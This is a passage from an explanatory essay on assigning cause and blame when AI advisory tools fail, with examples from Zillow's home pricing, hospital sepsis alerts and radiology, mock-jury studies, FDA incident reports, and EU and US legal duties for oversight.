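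Suppose the model predicts that a house will sell for $400,000 and that repairs and fees will cost $20,000, so Zillow would break even by paying $380,000. Managers raise the offer to $395,000, and the house later sells for $385,000. Zillow loses $30,000, half because the model overestimated the sale price and half because managers raised the offer. It would have lost the same amount if the prediction had been perfect and managers had added $30,000, or if the prediction had been $30,000 too high and managers had added nothing. The published write-down gives only the total loss, so it doesn't separate the model's errors from the managers' additions.

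Even the model's errors on the houses Zillow bought would be a biased sample of its errors. Owners often know about problems the model doesn't account for, such as a noisy neighbor, and are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose the model overvalues half of all houses by $20,000 and undervalues the other half by the same amount, so its errors average zero. If 60% of owners with high offers accept and only 20% of owners with low offers do, the houses Zillow buys are overvalued by $10,000 on average. The managers' additions could also change the model's apparent accuracy, because raising every offer would change which owners accept.

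This is the selective labels problem that arose with bail, but it is easier to solve here because many owners who refused an offer later sold to someone else, and public records in many states show the price. To divide the loss between the model and the human overrides, an investigator would need the model's original prediction for every house, each later change to the offer and the reason for it, whether the owner accepted, and the eventual sale price. The public has only some of the sale prices and the company's total losses, which could have come from a bad model, bad overrides or both.

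## Who is blamed when AI advice fails, and does blame follow the cause?

People often assign blame before anyone has worked out the cause of a failure, as Zillow's chief executive and shareholders did.

When an AI adviser fails, it helps to ask separately what caused the failure, who could have detected or prevented it, and whom a court or an employer will hold responsible. Suppose a software upgrade at the invented hospital cuts the link between the laboratory and the sepsis alert. The tool fills in normal lactate values and shows no alert for a patient with early sepsis. A doctor sends him home, and he dies. The broken link and the doctor's decision both contributed to his death. The team that runs the link could have noticed the missing values within hours, while the doctor could have noticed only that the patient looked ill. But the family's lawyer will probably start with the doctor,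 because she signed the discharge form.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) separates four forms of responsibility: legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. A court could clear the doctor while her medical board reprimands her, the hospital changes its procedures and a regulator orders a recall.

### Who could have noticed?

A doctor can't easily detect a decline in a tool from her own cases. In the earlier worked example, the tool's accuracy fell from 85% to 78%. If she learns the outcomes of 100 cases a year, she should expect the tool to get about 15 wrong in the first year and 22 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hospital that pools the cases of 20 such doctors would see errors rise from about 300 to 440, an increase far too large to be explained by chance.

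*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues on similar grounds against making doctors responsible for everything, because they can't inspect the training data, change an update or detect drift on their own. The review would make developers responsible for validating updates, hospitals for local testing and monitoring, and clinicians for interpreting the output for each patient.

| Cause | Who is best placed to notice | Who can repair it |
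|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Developer, or a hospital that tests each version | Developer |
| Broken data feed | Hospital's data team | Hospital or its software supplier |
| Changed patients | Hospital, from pooled results | Developer by retraining, hospital by restricting use |
| Too many false alarms | Hospital, from reviews of dismissed alerts | Whoever sets the threshold |
| Advice accepted without checking | Clinical managers, from planted mistakes | Managers and doctors |
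| Obvious signs missed in one patient | The doctor | The doctor |

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way the person nearest an automated system's failure takes the blame, which protects the reputation of a system she barely controls. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots stalled the aircraft. She argued that public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them little practice at flying by hand.

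Experiments on hypothetical car crashes support part of this idea. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge cases in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the human more than the machine.

By contrast, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, regardless of how difficult the situation was. The two results are compatible if a machine avoids blame mainly when a human working with it also made a mistake. An AI adviser always works with such a human, because a person makes the final decision.

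Elish's idea also implies that the blame is undeserved. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided, given how hard it is to stay alert while a car drives itself and then take over at once.

The worked example shows how this pattern could distort the explanation of a decline. Here are the doctors' wrong decisions per 1,000 patients.

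| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and tool both wrong from the start | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Doctor rejected correct advice | 30 | 48 | 18 |
| Doctor gave up a correct answer for wrong advice | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 120 | 198 | 78 |

The doctor made the final decision, so she was wrong in all 198 of the later cases. The tool was also wrong in 150 of them. If reviewers think like the people in Awad's study, they will blame the doctor more than the tool in those 150 cases and blame only the doctor in the other 48. Yet the averaged split attributed half of the increase to the tool. Even fair reviewers could reach the wrong conclusion about the decline, because they would be looking for mistakes in individual cases rather than for what changed between the two years.

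### Mock juries and radiologists

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI system's output affects the blame people put on a doctor. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They judged two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions, which differed in what the AI had found and whether jurors learned its error rate. Brown University gives these results for the brain bleed:

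| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors saw how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. Some of the difference in blame is reasonable, because a radiologist who rejects a correct warning had more information than one who never got a warning.

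The effect of the error rate is harder to explain. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it doesn't. That makes sense for a radiologist who contradicted the AI, but jurors who thought the AI was infallible should already have excused one who agreed with it. Perhaps the stated error rate was low enough to suggest that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

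The jurors decided only whether the radiologist was liable. The experiment therefore shows that AI can increase or reduce the blame on a doctor, but it does not show whether the developer or the hospital escapes blame, which is the other half of Elish's argument.

Real juries also see a biased sample of cases. Suppose an AI system checks 1,000 scans, 20 of which show a bleed, and flags 18 of the bleeds along with 72 healthy scans. A radiologist correctly rejects all 72 false alarms but also rejects one of the 18 correct flags. She has judged 89 of the 90 flags correctly, but of those 90 patients, only the one whose bleed she missed has a reason to sue. The jury hears that the AI was right and she was wrong. To decide whether she was careless, it would also need to know that 80% of the flags were false alarms.

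A hospital's procedures can also affect who is blamed. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 follow-up with 282 mock jurors. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. The AI was right and the radiologist wrong in both versions, but nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two. It makes sense to give credit for a second look, but a hospital often decides how its radiologists work, so their legal risk may depend on a choice they didn't make.

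Fear of blame can change how people use a tool. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and unnecessary tests. If the radiologist in the example accepted all 90 flags, she would catch one more bleed and send 72 healthy people for follow-up. The hospital would see reliance on the tool rise and might attribute this to carelessness, even though a lawsuit had caused it.

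Following AI advice may give doctors some legal protection. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged physicians who accepted or rejected AI advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who accept advice to give nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

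### Physicians who misjudged a faulty tool

Two experiments with 223 physicians give reason to doubt that doctors who use a tool every day are the best judges of whether it works. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed each physician 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician chose whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

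The classification was wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Treated: "high", "low" sensitivity | Rated effectiveness: "high", "low" | Correct rating for both |
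|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | 89%, 56% | 69.5, 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians) | 78%, 37% | 67.6, 47.2 | 0 |

Performativity can explain part of the first result. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high" patients would recover but only 48% of the "low" patients, because fewer "low" patients got a drug that worked. A physician who remembered only how many patients in each group had recovered would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

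That explanation doesn't work for the second experiment, where recovery didn't depend on the label or the drug. On average, each physician left about 25 patients untreated. About 18 of them would have recovered anyway, but most physicians still thought the drug helped.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had sensible reasons to defer to the AI. They knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental or validated. The participants came from an online platform and reported their own profession. No group saw the same labels without the mention of AI, so the experiments can't show that AI labels mislead physicians more than other labels do. The same researchers had found similar results in an earlier experiment with members of the public, which didn't present the labels as AI-based.

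In real work, people usually have other information to check a tool against. In Allegheny County, hotline staff could read a family's records, and they often corrected risk scores that a fault had made too low. An investigator should therefore take users' complaints seriously as a sign that something is wrong, but shouldn't rely on their impressions to identify the cause. Asking only the skeptics wouldn't help much, because in the first experiment, physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability made no detectable difference to how often they gave the treatment.

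### What incident reports can show

Official incident reports provide evidence from outside the laboratory, but they rarely identify a cause reliably. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports the FDA received between 2015 and October 2021 about medical devices with machine learning. The analysis separated problems with the device from problems with its use.

| | Reports | Reports that described harm |
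|---|---|---|
| Device problem | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Use problem | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |

Most of the device problems were mechanical, such as a scanner that stopped halfway or moved unexpectedly, and one model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. The main problem was how an algorithm processed its data in only 25 reports, so these reports do not show that AI is at fault in 93% of failures.

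Among reported incidents, use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm. But harmless use problems may be underreported, because a doctor who misreads a tool and corrects herself a minute later has little reason to tell the FDA. If 182 of these went unreported, only 10 of 200 use problems would have involved harm, or 5%, which is lower than the share for device problems.

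People also can't calculate how often a tool causes harm from these reports, because the reports don't include how many times it was used. A device with 30 harmful incidents in 10 million uses causes harm three times per million uses, while one with only five incidents in 10,000 uses causes harm at a rate of 500 per million. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that such reports rarely separate the AI from the hardware, data transfer and workflow around it.

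Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports. They know their devices well, but they have an interest in how people explain a failure, and several attributed incidents to user error. The researchers had to classify each case from these accounts, which they couldn't verify.

Later and larger collections have similar limits. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, but the vast majority concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, neither of which has much in common with a sepsis alert.

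Recalls provide a little more evidence. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which companies had recalled 43 of 903 FDA-authorized AI devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that devices with use-related problems, or with too little information in their reports, had a higher risk of recall. A pattern of misuse can therefore be a sign that the product needs to change.

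### What a useful report would record

To attribute a failure, an investigator has to reconstruct what happened between the patient's arrival and the treatment. Five fields cover most of this.

| Field | What to record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, threshold and settings at the time | An update and a long-standing fault |
| Input | The values the tool received, when they arrived and which were missing | A broken feed and a bad prediction |
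| Output | The risk or advice, and when it appeared on the screen | Wrong advice and advice that came too late |
| User response | Whether she saw, followed or dismissed it, and why | An unseen alert and a rejected one |
| Action | What staff ordered and did, and when | A bad decision and a delay after a good one |

Suppose a patient with sepsis gets antibiotics four hours late. If the record shows a missing lactate result, a predicted risk of 12% and no alert, the investigator should check the data feed first. If it shows complete inputs, an alert at 62% and a dismissal after three seconds, the doctor rejected a correct warning, though the investigator should also ask how many false alerts she had seen that night. If she ordered antibiotics at once but a nurse gave them four hours later, neither the tool nor the doctor's decision caused the delay.

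The hospital should keep these records itself. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that institutions keep their own record of the deployed version rather than depend on the vendor's. The hospital also needs the same fields for a random sample of ordinary cases, along with the total number of uses. If lactate was missing in 30% of harmful cases, its absence suggests a cause only if it was missing much less often in the ordinary cases.

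### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the organization that uses it. Three articles matter most here:

- Article 14 covers design. As *Beyond Automation* explains, developers must build the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it.
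- Article 26 covers use. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

The earlier examples compare one year with the next, so the minimum six months of logs would not be enough to diagnose most of the declines in them. A hospital that wants to make such comparisons has to keep its logs longer.

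These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 set a starting date of August 2, 2027 for devices that need outside approval, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Until they do apply, the main European law for such tools is the Medical Device Regulation, which has no specific requirement for human oversight, according to *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*.

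The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A company can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.

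Under the directive, liability to the patient doesn't depend on each party's share of the cause. If a defective tool and a doctor's mistake together injure a patient, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. How much of the injury came from the tool and how much from its use may still matter afterwards, when the manufacturer and the hospital argue over who should pay. Doctors and hospitals remain subject to national negligence law.

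In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days of learning of them. Because they report only after an incident, these reports won't reveal a slow decline that nobody has noticed. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the FDA increasingly emphasizes monitoring after deployment and controlled changes to AI devices. But the FDA's 2025 request for comment on real-world monitoring asked for ideas and did not create new duties.

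The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, has proposed distinct responsibilities for physicians, developers and healthcare organizations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). Doctors have an obvious interest in sharing liability, but the proposal also fits the evidence about who can detect which fault.

### What oversight requires

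Both the law and professional guidance rely heavily on a person to supervise the tool. Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a 2026 paper in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that, besides being present, a clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene.

Earlier cases show how people using AI advice can lack the knowledge, time, authority or opportunity to intervene. Doctors may not know that an update moved a model's errors to elderly patients. Clinicians may have too little time because they get too many alerts. In Allegheny County, hotline staff had limited authority because they needed a supervisor's approval to set aside a high score. At Penda Health, drug warnings came too late to give clinicians much chance to intervene.

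*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* names the situation in which someone is responsible for more checking of a system than they have the means to do. This is close to Elish's crumple zone, but it can be identified before anything goes wrong. A hospital could work out how much time each doctor needs per shift to check outputs properly and compare it with the time she has. At two minutes per check, 60 outputs would take two hours.

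The research review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* points out that a required signature records that someone reviewed a decision but doesn't prove that they had any real power over it. The review also found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error, so there is little evidence on what happens to patients or staff afterwards. Mingels and Penders (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts, and the clinicians reported limited legal and organizational support for dealing with such errors.

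Oversight may also fade once a tool is in use. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight vanishes when the software goes live, because researchers often stop writing about a project soon after its launch, and a hospital may have arrangements that no paper mentions. Oversight can continue after launch, as it did at Penda, which tracked unresolved warnings and coached its clinicians after introducing its adviser.

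### Is foreseeable misuse a design fault?

Some of the 266 incident reports concern a home heart monitor that could detect irregular rhythms but not heart attacks. In five cases, it reported a normal rhythm for people who were having a heart attack. The reading may well have been correct, since a heart attack doesn't always disturb the rhythm. One person delayed going to hospital because of the reading. The manufacturer attributed these cases to user error, because the label stated that the device didn't detect heart attacks.

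The manufacturer could easily have foreseen that someone with chest pain would take "normal" to mean "safe", and could have put the limitation next to the result, where a frightened person would see it. On this view, misuse that a designer could have predicted and easily prevented is a fault in the product. European law partly supports this view. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and courts that apply the Product Liability Directive must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product.

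The colonoscopy study in Seoul also supports this view, because the same doctors found more adenomas with the software that produced fewer false alarms. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarizes an article in which law professor W. Nicholson Price argues that current oversight depends too much on individual clinicians. A viewpoint from *The Lancet*, excerpted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?*, proposes moving liability from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy AI. It adds that constant human supervision is especially unrealistic in poorer countries, where clinicians have so many patients.

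The case for holding doctors responsible is that, unlike ordinary consumers, they have training, can examine the patient, and often know things the tool doesn't. Patients expect them to use that knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered supervision by the endoscopist necessary. If developers paid for every bad decision, doctors would have less reason to check the advice. Developers might also protect themselves with so many warnings that doctors stopped reading them.

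Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different mistakes. Counting how many people make the mistake is one way to tell which applies. Suppose a hospital tests 40 doctors with the same wrong recommendation. If 30 accept it, replacing or disciplining one doctor will achieve little, and the hospital should look at the screen, the workload and the training. If two accept it, the problem probably lies with those two. The count alone isn't conclusive, because a whole profession can share a bad habit. The hospital could therefore randomly show some doctors a redesigned screen. If only 10 of 40 accept the wrong recommendation there, the original design caused much of the problem, and the developer has a practical way to reduce it.

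The 10 doctors who still accept the bad advice may also be at fault. If the patient's chart plainly contradicted the recommendation and they had time to read the chart, they should have rejected the advice even with the old screen, and a better design wouldn't excuse them.
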